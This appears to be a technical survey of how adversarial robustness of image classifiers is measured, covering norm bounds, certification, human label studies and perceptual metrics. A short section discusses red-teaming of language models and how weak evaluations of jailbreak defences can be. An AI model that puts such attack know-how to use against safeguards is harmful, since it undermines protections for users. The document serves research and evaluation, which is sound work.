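In practice $p$ has to be estimated. The standard procedure, described in *RRISE* (2026), is to label between 500 and 10,000 noisy copies, compute a lower confidence bound for $p$ and issue a certificate only if the bound exceeds one half. The limited number of copies caps the radius. Even if all 10,000 get the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2$\sigma$, or 0.80 in the example. More noise raises the cap but makes the copies harder to recognise, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that no single noise level works well at all radii. *LipNeXt* (2026)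 objects that thousands of runs per image take too much computation, and that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high where security depends on the certificate.

Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49% of ImageNet photographs for L2 changes below 0.5. Such a change could move one colour value by 127 steps, but it is tiny if spread over the whole photograph. Covering every change RobustBench permits on ImageNet would require a radius of about 6.1 for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that noise of equal strength in every direction certifies only L2 balls. Most shifts, rotations and recolourings therefore lie far outside the guarantee.

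A proof and an attack together can still narrow down a classifier's robustness to a small range. The last classifier in the table uses a different certification method. The proof covers 32.24% of images, and the classifier labels 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy must lie between those figures. The drawback is that it mislabels more than half of all unmodified images.

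### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues accept small changes as a subject for basic research. Their objection is to papers that present defences against them as security. They sort attackers by what limits their choice of input:

| Constraint | Who chooses the starting point? | What must the input achieve? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | chance | nobody can tell it from the original | none found |
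| Content-preserving change | chance | it keeps the original's content | evading a filter with a photograph of a particular person |
| Non-suspicious input | attacker | it looks or sounds genuine to people | a hidden command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
| Content-constrained input | attacker | it carries a certain kind of content | spam, malware |
| No constraint | attacker | it produces the error | unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

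Norm-bounded attacks come closest to modelling an attacker whose input must stay indistinguishable from a given original. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would face this constraint and found no compelling example. Attackers often benefit from subtlety but can usually succeed without it.

They also examined the examples that other papers used as motivation. A common one was a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car. But anyone who wants the car to miss the sign can knock it over, which takes no expertise and works in any light, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Another paper described a cheque altered so that a machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who compares the cheque with the recorded amount would reverse the payment, so ordinary forgery might work better.

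Their strongest argument concerns an attacker who submits unmodified images until the classifier mislabels one. Hardening a classifier usually makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on such images. According to Bunzel, the 98 hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers average 87.5% accuracy on unmodified images, about 7.6 points below ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design.

Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed. He argued that, against an attacker, ordinary test error matters less than whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. He wanted developers to weight accuracy with and without an attack by how often they expect each. If a fraction $q$ of inputs comes from an attacker who respects the bound, a classifier with ordinary accuracy $a$ and robust accuracy $r$ gets $(1-q)a+qr$ right. On the RobustBench figures, the 2017 classifier beats the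 ordinarily trained one only if more than 15% of inputs are attacks, while the current leader needs only 1.5%. Against the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which gets 99.5% of untouched images right, the leader would need about 7%, assuming the ordinary classifier fails completely under attack. The accuracy lost to hardening is therefore a weaker objection than it was, but the objection that attackers won't respect the bound is as strong as before.

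### A prohibited upload and an altered photograph

Suppose someone wants to harass a person by posting a compromising photograph that a site's filter should block. The uploader can change the picture visibly, as long as the victim stays recognisable. A norm bound excludes most of these changes. A filter that fails within the bound has a weakness, but passing is little evidence that it would stop this uploader.

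The usual test also gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage, because it assumes that they know the filter's internal parameters. Gilmer and colleagues note that a site might ban the attacker's account after one attempt. A realistic test would let the attacker make far larger changes to the input but far fewer queries.

A troll who is content to post any prohibited image can also choose which one to alter. The robustness formula averages over the originals, which is appropriate for an attacker who has to use one particular picture. Suppose the filter withstands every permitted change to 99% of prohibited images. A troll with 100 randomly chosen images would have a 63% chance of having at least one that a permitted change could get past the filter.

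A norm bound fits better when someone will compare the altered photograph with the original. For example, a person might submit an altered photograph to an office that has the original on file, hoping that software will misread it and that a clerk who checks won't notice the change. A visible change would defeat the purpose, so a limit on visible difference suits this case.

Even so, a bound of 8/255 represents this constraint poorly. Participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study often noticed changes of that size at a glance, and a clerk with both pictures on a desk has more time to look. The bound also usually forbids shifting the picture by one pixel, which the clerk would hardly notice. How much an attacker can change without being caught depends on how long the clerk looks and how suspicious the clerk is. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about indistinguishability in general.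 A norm bound would describe the attacker exactly only if software compared the pictures and accepted any copy whose pixel values were within a fixed tolerance of the original's.

### Attacks without a norm bound

The most direct response is to drop the bound. An unrestricted adversarial example is any input that people label with confidence and the classifier gets wrong, however far it is from an original. People produce these with little effort. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that users had posted of mistakes by a phone app that detects hot dogs in photographs. The app had misclassified a granola bar and a traffic cone, among other objects.

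Removing the norm bound matches what many real attackers can do, but it also gives up most of the bound's advantages. People have to judge whether each image's label is still correct. The search has no natural limits, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of safety. There is also no radius within which to certify robustness.

Other researchers replace the norm ball with a different set of changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training against models of natural variation, such as plainly visible changes in lighting or weather. RobustBench has a separate list for common image corruptions, but it averages results over them, so it measures reliability when no attacker chooses the corruption.

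Suites of unforeseen attacks test a classifier on kinds of change that its designers did not train it to resist. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their LPIPS-trained classifiers on four such attacks, none of which used LPIPS. A suite like this makes it harder to succeed by training for a single norm. But it can only contain attacks that somebody has thought of, a weakness that *Lipschitz Thinking* finds in all testing on known cases. Once the suite is public, designers can also train for it.

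Defenders can therefore reply that norm bounds are still the best place to start. *From Approximation to Emergence* takes roughly this view, since a norm defines exactly what the attacker may do. The claim that passing is necessary for security holds when the real attacker knows as much about the safeguard as the simulated one, but a filter that fails against an attacker with full knowledge of its parameters may still withstand someone who gets three attempts.

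### Language models

Rando and colleagues call small changes to images a "toy" problem, and a decade of work has not solved it. They are worried because researchers have since moved on to attacks on language models, which are closer to real security but, in their view, harder to define, solve and evaluate.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but an attack on a language model has to be judged by whether the answer is harmful, and researchers usually leave that to another language model. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can then score almost perfectly, because it blocks the answers the judge would flag, and the judge doesn't count the harmful answers that both models miss. It is also unclear what counts as an attack, since asking a model to repeat a harmful text produces harmful output but exposes no new weakness.

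Attacks are also harder to search for in text, because text comes in discrete units and an attack can't follow a gradient in small steps. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do, so a low success rate for an automated attack is poor evidence of robustness. When the model is a commercial service that changes without notice, other researchers may be unable to repeat the test.

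They consider the opposing view that the field has moved on from toy problems to the real one. They concede that newer models seem harder to attack, but attribute this to better average behaviour and see little improvement in the worst case.

This position is compatible with Gilmer and colleagues' complaint, although the two seem opposed. Gilmer and colleagues object to calling a defence secure on the grounds that it resists changes no attacker needs to make. Rando and colleagues value the same restricted problem as science, because researchers can measure their progress on it. Both want papers to state whether their purpose is security or science. Researchers could restrict attacks on language models in a similar way, for instance by allowing an attacker to add only a fixed-length prefix to a request. Results would become easier to compare, but a developer who used them to claim security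 would have to explain why a real attacker would add only a prefix.

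## Can a threshold be so wide that the right answer changes?

Robust accuracy makes sense only if the original label still fits the attacked image. RobustBench's thresholds were meant to meet this condition, but researchers who showed attacked images to people found that the label often no longer fit.

### Two opposite errors

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) describes two ways a classifier $f$ can fail near an image $x$ that it labels correctly. Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the label people give $x$, and let $x'$ be a changed version of $x$ within the threshold, so $\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$.

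$$\text{Sensitivity error:}\quad f(x')\neq f(x)$$

$$\text{Invariance error:}\quad f(x')=f(x)\ \text{ although }\ \mathcal{O}(x')\neq\mathcal{O}(x)$$

A classifier makes a sensitivity error when it changes its label even though people would still give $x'$ the old one. It makes an invariance error when it keeps the old label even though people now see a different class, so an image that nobody can label doesn't count. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, but overly invariant classifiers still labeled it a 3. A content filter would make this kind of error if it passed a harmless picture to which somebody had added a small prohibited symbol.

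Ordinary robustness tests search only for sensitivity errors, in which a model changes its answer even though the right answer has stayed the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows what these tests miss, using the example of a classifier that gives every image the same label. No attack can change its answer, even when an image is altered so much that the right answer changes.

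An ordinary accuracy test would reveal the flaw in that classifier, but not in their next example. In it, a digit classifier first turns every pixel black or white, with the cut-off at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This barely reduces accuracy on MNIST, where most pixels are already close to 0 or 1. A change of 0.4 cannot push a fully black or white pixel across the cut-off, so the classifier is very robust to changes of that size. But a person can see grey strokes at 0.4, and a few of them can turn a 1 into a 4.

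One flaw can cause both errors. In another experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues used points on two spheres with the same centre, in 500 dimensions, and a classifier that had to tell the inner sphere from the outer one. The classifier measured each point's distance from the centre but ignored ten of the coordinates. It was almost perfect on test data. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere until so much of its distance from the centre lies in the ignored coordinates that the classifier places it on the inner sphere, which is a sensitivity error. The attacker can also increase only the ignored coordinates of a point on the inner sphere until it reaches the outer one. The classifier still places it on the inner sphere, which is an invariance error. Sensitivity attacks fail on every point of the inner sphere, so a sensitivity test that used only those points would miss the flaw.

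### Distances that agree with human labels

Both errors could be avoided with one threshold if distance always agreed with the labels. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance $d$ aligned with human labels if, for every image $x$, all images with the same label are closer to $x$ than any image with a different label:

$$\mathcal{O}(x_1)=\mathcal{O}(x)\ \text{ and }\ \mathcal{O}(x_2)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad d(x,x_1)<d(x,x_2)$$

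Pixel norms are not aligned, because they can score a change that alters the right answer as smaller than one that preserves it. In the earlier greyscale example, brightening the whole picture gave an L2 distance of 8.0, while changing a small square, which might erase a pedestrian, gave 6.3. An L2 threshold of 8 permits both changes, so a classifier that keeps its answer throughout that range will still report a pedestrian if the square has erased one. A threshold of 6 excludes both changes, so the evaluation provides no evidence about that change in brightness.

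The same dilemma arises for any distance that is not aligned. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that changes the correct label of $x$. If the threshold is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a classifier that never changes its answer within that threshold must make an invariance error. If the threshold is smaller, some harmless changes may lie outside it, and the classifier may fail on those.

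Jacobsen and colleagues give an example with a photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry. Removing the ball changed the picture by an L2 norm of 23.2, slightly less than the 24.3 of an imperceptible change. They concede that the example is ambiguous because the original showed both objects. Both distances are also nearly four times the largest that RobustBench's bound for photographs allows at a common image size, so the example doesn't show that this bound is too wide.

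Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a perfectly aligned distance metric is as hard as solving the classification task itself. The proof uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the closest stored example. Suppose somebody has an aligned distance metric for handwritten digits and stores one example of each digit. If a new image shows a 3, alignment guarantees that it is closer to the stored 3 than to the other nine examples. The same holds for every digit, so the classifier always gives the right label.

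The reverse, building an aligned distance from a perfect classifier, is simpler. The distance between two images is 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

An evaluator who had an aligned distance would thus already have a better classifier than the one under test. Perfect alignment requires any two pictures of dogs, however different, to be closer to each other than either is to a picture of a cat. The proof rules out a metric that does this, but it doesn't rule out improving on current metrics. Evaluators need only a set of changes around each original that leaves its label correct. A small enough threshold usually provides such a set, though it also excludes many harmless changes, and evaluators can have people check a sample of the permitted images.

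### Handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST because it was the only image task on which classifiers had become robust to large changes. For each original digit, their software searched for a digit of another class that came close to it after small shifts, rotations and similar adjustments, then moved the original towards that digit as far as the threshold allowed. The method did not use a classifier, so the researchers could test every classifier on the same images. They made 100 images for each norm, and one researcher also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified.

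| Images | Share whose label changed |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% |
| L0, about 26 of 784 pixels changed | 55% |
| L-infinity of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier became known for its robustness at a limit of 0.3. The automated figures understate how often the correct label can change, since at 0.4 a person with an image editor changed it more than twice as often as the software did.

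It is unclear how changed labels were counted. Tramèr and colleagues say that at least 70% of the evaluators had to agree on a new label. But for the 100 L0 images, they report 55 with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus, which adds up to 107. Jacobsen and colleagues, a group that includes all five of those researchers, also report success rates of 55% for the L0 images and 21% for the L-infinity ones, but say that people reached the 70% level on only 48 and 14 images respectively. The higher figures probably count the most common answer, even when fewer than 70% of the evaluators chose it.

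One certified classifier is proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with human viewers only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the images edited by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about the rate of random guessing.

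These figures follow almost directly from the table. People gave 37% of the automated images a new label, so a classifier that never changes its answer can agree with them on only about 63%. Any classifier that is fully robust at 0.4 would have the same limit. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, and on many of these images the answer should have changed.

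### Training against larger changes

Tramèr and colleagues also argue that robust training makes invariance errors more common. On images whose label had changed, they compared an undefended classifier with five hardened ones, some of which were built to resist other kinds of change. On the L0 images, the undefended classifier agreed with people 80% of the time and the hardened ones between 27% and 58%. At an L-infinity limit of 0.4, agreement was 51% for the undefended classifier and 8% to 27% for the hardened ones.

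This comparison depends on which undefended classifier is used. The one in the earlier study by Jacobsen and colleagues agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images and none of the L-infinity ones, so two of the hardened classifiers did slightly better than it on the L0 images. The samples are also small. At 0.3, only about 21 of the automated images had a new label.

Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained classifiers of the same design to resist changes of different sizes, up to 0.4. Classifiers trained on larger changes matched people's answers less often on images whose label had changed. Training at 0.2 gave almost no protection against ordinary attacks at 0.3, where robust accuracy was 6%. But it still made the classifier worse than an undefended one at detecting changes of 0.3 or more that altered the label.

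A test set can hide this fault because its images vary less than the images people can recognise. MNIST digits are centred and upright, so the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, even after changes of 0.4. This clue is of little use for identifying 8s in general, but a classifier that relies on it can still score well on test digits that are also centred and upright. When the researchers added shifted and rotated digits to the training data, the classifiers agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

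### Invalid examples on CIFAR-10

The right answer can also change in colour photographs, even though their usual limit of 8/255 is about a tenth of the 0.3 or 0.4 used for digits. Tramèr and colleagues predicted that other tasks would be affected once classifiers became robust enough. Four years later, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks within 8/255 on their record-setting CIFAR-10 classifier produced many invalid examples, meaning images that satisfy the threshold but no longer match their labels.

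Under AutoAttack, the classifier labeled 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly and failed on the other 2,629. The failures include 632 images that it mislabels even without an attack. Three people and OpenAI's GPT-4 chose one of the ten labels for each of the 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. This made 1,902 images valid and 727 invalid.

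About 39% of the invalid images were deceptive, meaning the classifier and most of the people gave the same wrong label. In one case, an attacked image of a horse looked like a dog. The other invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object. The usual score counts the classifier's answer as an error even on a deceptive image, where it matches what people see.

The proposed correction removes the invalid images from the test:

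$$R_{\text{valid}}=\frac{n_{\text{correct}}}{n-n_{\text{invalid}}}=\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000-727}=\frac{7{,}371}{9{,}273}=79.49\%$$

The score rises from 73.71% to 79.49% although the classifier hasn't changed. However, the formula leaves open whether the classifier would also fail on valid versions of the 727 images. The failing version that AutoAttack produced for each was invalid. Robust accuracy would still be 73.71% if the classifier failed on a valid version of every one of these images, and 80.98% if it withstood every valid change to them, since they would then all count as successes.

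The raters also looked only at images the classifier got wrong, and removing invalid images from the failures alone can only raise the score. Some of the 7,371 successes may be invariance errors, where the attacked image showed something new and the classifier kept the old label.

Each classifier would also need its own list of invalid images, because attacks produce different images for different classifiers. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on hardened networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Uncorrected scores may therefore penalise the strongest classifiers most.

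### The human ceiling

If people can't recognise some of the attacked images, we shouldn't expect any classifier to score 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate the human limit at 90.46%. They assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the classifier got right, and add the roughly 1,675 of the other 2,629 that the three raters got right on average. Their estimate is close to where they predict accuracy will plateau with further scaling.

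Counting only valid images barely changes the gap between people and the best classifier. On all images, people score 90.46% and the classifier 73.71%. On valid images, people's estimated score rises to 96.46%, against 79.49% for the classifier, so the gap is about 17 points either way. Invalid images put a perfect score out of reach, but they don't explain why the classifier does so much worse than people.

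The estimate is also rough. All three human raters belonged to the research team and already knew the data set, but they had no extensive training for the task. Some of the difficulty also comes from CIFAR-10's tiny pictures rather than the attacks. The raters were far more accurate on the unattacked versions of the same images, though, which suggests that the attacks caused most of their errors. The attacked images were designed to fool the classifier, so, as Bartoldson and colleagues note, the human figure doesn't measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them. The team published some of the images as an online quiz so that others could add to the evidence.

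Training may produce invalid examples too. In one case, the weaker attack used in training turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. The classifier then has to learn to call it a horse, which could teach it the kind of invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in digit classifiers. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that researchers could also remove invalid images during training, but call their results on this preliminary.

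### The top of the ranking

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked this classifier first on CIFAR-10, at the uncorrected 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranked it first, but tested it on a quarter of the images and with fewer attacks, which raised scores by about half a point. The second entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same classifier, and the third is a smaller classifier from the same team.

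*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, not on the list, of 74.97% under AutoAttack at the same limit, for a network with a different design. A stronger attack may lower that figure, as happened with MeanSparse.

The top two entries in the ranking are 0.61 points apart, or 61 images, and Wu and colleagues' classifier is 126 images ahead of the leader. Both gaps are small compared with the 727 of the leader's failures that the raters judged invalid. Without a similar check of the other classifiers' images, nobody can tell whether the order would stay the same on valid images.

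### Visible changes that keep the label

A change can be far larger than the usual limit of 8/255 and still leave the label correct. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, overlaid coloured geometric patterns on photographs and set no limit on the size of the change. The strongest version had an opacity of 128 out of 255, so it could move a pixel value by about half the full range, or 16 times the usual limit.

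Six people sorted the pictures into ten categories, with no time limit, and were right more than 93% of the time at every opacity. The best of five classifiers mislabelled about 13% of the pictures at the highest opacity. The comparison is approximate, because each person saw only 25 pictures at each opacity while the classifiers labelled the whole data set. The ten categories were also easy to tell apart. A pattern that leaves a dog recognisable might still hide its breed, so whether a change is valid could depend on the set of labels.

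An L-infinity threshold wide enough to permit these patterns would also let an attacker replace much of a picture's content. Zimmerli and colleagues avoided this problem by specifying the pattern's permitted shape, colours and opacity directly, and checking with people that the correct label stayed the same. Jacobsen and colleagues also recommend human studies where software can't determine the true label. They warn that a single radius may not suit a whole data set because some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others. For example, adding a stroke or two can turn a 1 into a 7 or a 4.

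## Does robustness under one metric carry over to another?

Adversarial training attacks each training image and then adjusts the classifier so that it labels the attacked version correctly. The metric and threshold that limit the attack therefore decide which changes the classifier learns to withstand. For a classifier $f$ with parameters $\theta$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

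where $y$ is the correct label of image $x$ and the loss $L$ is high when the classifier gives that label a low probability. Researchers usually choose a pixel norm for $d$. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS instead and called the method perceptual adversarial training. They wanted one classifier that would resist many kinds of change, including kinds it had not met in training.

### Training under an LPIPS threshold

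Laidlaw and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with a faster version of LPA, their attack under an LPIPS limit. The faster version doesn't bring its result back inside the limit at the end, so some training images exceed it. This is harmless in training but would invalidate a test. They also attacked only images that the classifier already labelled correctly, which improved accuracy on untouched images but reduced robustness somewhat.

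The table shows some of their 2020 results on CIFAR-10. The spatial attack warps the picture slightly. The "All four" column gives the share of images on which the classifier withstood all four attacks listed to its left. The last column is for LPA with an LPIPS limit of 0.5.

| Trained against | Untouched | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
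| Nothing | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All four, worst case | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

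The classifier trained against L-infinity attacks kept 49.0% accuracy under that norm, but only 19.2% under L2 and 4.8% under small warps. LPA fooled it on every image. Training against warps gave almost no protection against attacks under either norm. Some robustness did carry over. Both norm-trained classifiers did well against recolouring, and the one trained for L2 kept 39.5% accuracy under L-infinity.

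These columns don't show how much robustness is lost when the metric changes, because the limits weren't matched across metrics. The L2 limit of 1.0 is twice RobustBench's limit for these images, and a smaller limit would have given a smaller drop.

ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, allows a fairer comparison, because people in Laidlaw and colleagues' viewer study noticed L-infinity changes of 4/255 about as often as L2 changes of 1,200 (on the 0 to 255 scale). The classifier trained for L-infinity kept 55.7% accuracy under the first limit and 3.7% under the second. Moving every colour value of a 224 by 224 photograph by 4 steps, the most the L-infinity limit allows, gives an L2 change of about 1,550. The L2 attack therefore lowered accuracy more with a smaller L2 change. It can do this because it can concentrate the change in a few places, which L-infinity training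 didn't prepare the classifier for.

On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues tested classifiers against five attack types together: L-infinity, L2, warping, recolouring and changes to JPEG coefficients. Accuracy against all five was 0.5% after L-infinity training, 12.3% after L2 training and 32.5% after LPIPS training, although the LPIPS-trained classifier had not trained against any of the five.

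They explain the gain by measuring the attacked images. Different attack types produced very different pixel norms but similar LPIPS distances. An L-infinity limit large enough to cover all of them would make training work badly, whereas a moderate LPIPS limit covers them. LPA succeeded on nearly all the images where the L2 or spatial attack did, while the sets of images on which the L2 and spatial attacks succeeded overlapped only partly.

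The lead of 32.5% over 12.3% somewhat overstates the method's advantage because it leaves out the strongest competitor, which trains against every attack type and learns from whichever does the most damage. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this required too much computation to run on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, the competitor reached 21.4%, compared with 27.8% for LPIPS training, but scored 12 points higher on unmodified images. However, LPIPS training took a quarter of the time, and the competitor had the advantage of training on the same attacks used in the test.

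LPIPS training also gave little robustness under LPIPS. The best ImageNet-100 classifier had 2.4% accuracy under LPA when AlexNet was used to measure distance. A comparable classifier had at least 39.6% when its own activations were used instead. The distance limit was 0.5 for AlexNet and 0.25 for the classifier's own activations, because AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large. So robustness may not carry over even between two versions of one metric.

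### Later results against several attack types

LPIPS-trained classifiers, including one from Laidlaw and colleagues, were still among the leading CIFAR-10 entries in *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a public ranking of robustness to many kinds of attack. The benchmark also tests PPGD and LPA, the two attacks limited by LPIPS, and this may favour classifiers trained under that metric.

More recent work mostly combines norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten classifiers from RobustBench under several norms and found that their worst-case robustness across norms averaged 23.5 percentage points below their L-infinity score. For classifiers trained under L-infinity, L1 attacks were consistently the most damaging. An L1 limit lets an attacker make large changes to a few pixels, so this is the same weakness that the L2 attack exposed on ImageNet-100.

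*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports 39.65% accuracy on ImageNet-100 against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, compared with 37.52% and 35.84% for two earlier methods. The seven-point gap between this result and the 32.5% from 2020 doesn't show that the field has improved, because the two tests use different attacks. The newer test includes no warping, recolouring or JPEG changes, and the older one includes no L1 attack, so a classifier could lead on either test and trail on the other.

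Tests that use the same three norms can still differ in how large a change they allow. *S2O* (2026) reports the best CIFAR-10 accuracy against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together at two sets of limits. The first allows an L-infinity change of 2/255 and an L2 change of 0.5, and the second allows 8/255 and 1.5. The L1 limit is 12 in both. A figure for "accuracy against the union of attacks" can't be interpreted without all three limits.

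### Equal norms, unequal visibility

Attacks that meet the same threshold can still differ in how easily people notice them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, showed ten people 40 pictures each, ten from each of four attack methods, all with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. The researchers told participants that half the pictures were altered, although all of them were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84% of the pictures from one method, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two.

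These shares rank the methods but don't measure how visible each one is. Each participant had to pick 20 of 40 pictures, so the average would be 50% even if all four methods were invisible or all four were obvious. A separate test mixed 25 unaltered pictures with 25 altered by one of the two least conspicuous methods. People identified 42% of the altered pictures at 16/255 and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. At 8/255 they identified 27.4% and wrongly flagged 6.9%. At 16/255, the same method scored about 30% when people had to pick 20 pictures and 42% in the separate test.

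Image changes held to the same norm limit can also score differently on other metrics. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) compares ways of altering a street photograph so that AI models can't work out where it was taken. Two of them, MM-PGD and GeoShield, had the same L-infinity limit of 8/255, or 0.031. The VeilLens method repaints telltale details such as signs, and another method blurs any text. The table gives each method's averages over 100 photographs, with the largest pixel change on a scale from 0 to 1.

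| Protection | Largest change | Pixels changed | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred text | 0.343 | 0.5% | 47.7 dB | 0.006 |
| MM-PGD | 0.035 | 61.3% | 45.5 dB | 0.035 |
| VeilLens | 0.786 | 19.7% | 28.7 dB | 0.109 |
| GeoShield | 0.031 | 99.3% | 34.2 dB | 0.273 |

GeoShield has 7.7 times the LPIPS of MM-PGD at the same limit, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the larger share of pixels GeoShield changes. VeilLens makes changes about 25 times as large as GeoShield's but has less than half its LPIPS. By PSNR, however, GeoShield's images are closer to the originals than VeilLens's. The comparison involved no human viewers, so it can't show which metric better matches what people see.

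The L1 norm leaves even more room, because it limits only the total change. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an L1 budget of 20 could change 20 of them from 0 to 1, or 1,275 of them by 4/255 each. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, 2026) kept that budget for ImageNet photographs but also capped the change to any single value. With a cap of 4/255, one attack's median LPIPS fell by about 68% and its median DISTS by about 62%, while its success rate dropped only from 89% to 85%.

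LPIPS could have fallen partly because the capped attack used less of its budget, which the LPIPS comparison did not control for. In a separate test, Shirian and colleagues matched the total change actually made and found that the capped changes were still far more spread out. They state that lower distances are not evidence that people can't see the changes.

### Image safety classifiers and low LPIPS scores

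Papers on safety classifiers for images often need to claim that an altered picture looks the same as the original. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) study attacks that make such classifiers reject harmless pictures. They require the altered picture to be "visually indistinguishable" from the original and enforce this with a small L-infinity limit. The experiments above give reason to doubt that a norm alone can ensure that the two pictures look the same. Without human raters, a low LPIPS score is also weaker evidence than it seems, even though Zhang and colleagues fitted LPIPS to human judgements.

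The same score can accompany very different amounts of visible damage. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) found considerable distortion in a picture of a face at an LPIPS of about 0.15, but much less visible distortion in pictures of objects at similar scores. This finding rests on the researchers' own inspection of selected images. *JLD* (2026), which proposes a rival metric, provides firmer evidence from human quality ratings of 125 combinations of distortion type and strength. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.76 for LPIPS based on VGG and 0.93 for DISTS. For three kinds of colour distortion, LPIPS missed the average rating by more than a point.

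To find the worst disagreements between the metrics, *JLD* also took images with nearly identical LPIPS scores and used its own metric to pick the closest to the original and the farthest from it. People's average ratings of the two differed by 2.2 points. The gap was 0.64 points in the reverse test, which used LPIPS to pick from images with nearly identical scores on *JLD*'s metric. An evaluator who accepts every image below an LPIPS threshold could therefore accept both a barely marked picture and a badly damaged one.

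LPIPS can also rank methods wrongly. *GigaBench* (2026) compared families of software for enlarging very large images, and LPIPS ranked them in the same order as PSNR, which differed from the order people preferred. Enlargement is a different task from attack, but LPIPS is the standard perceptual metric for it.

The more serious problem for a safety classifier is that LPIPS can be low even when an edit removes what made a picture harmful. Blurring the text in Jin and colleagues' street photographs gave an LPIPS of 0.006, the lowest in their comparison. If a picture is harmful because of its caption, a classifier that changes its answer once the caption is illegible may be right. A low LPIPS doesn't show whether the new answer is correct, so a person has to look at the altered picture and decide whether its original label, harmful or harmless, still applies.

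In the attack that Shi and colleagues describe, people find the altered picture online and reuse it without ever seeing the original. A full-reference metric such as LPIPS is therefore the wrong test of whether they would notice the alteration, because it compares the altered picture with the original.

The attacks still expose a real weakness if changing each pixel by a few steps reverses a classifier's decision, and measuring the norm is enough to show this. But the claim that people would see no difference needs evidence from human raters.

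### Which comparisons between defences are valid?

Two defences are comparable if they face equally strong attacks under the same metric and threshold. With LPIPS, the same network must also measure the distance for both. *Robust CurveMoE*'s lead over the two earlier methods comes from a comparison of this kind. Croce and colleagues argue that clearly defined threat models make it possible to see which training ideas work.

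Even if one defence withstands more of the changes permitted under a norm than another, it may not withstand more invisible changes, because attacks on the two defences may be the same size under that norm but differ in how visible they are.

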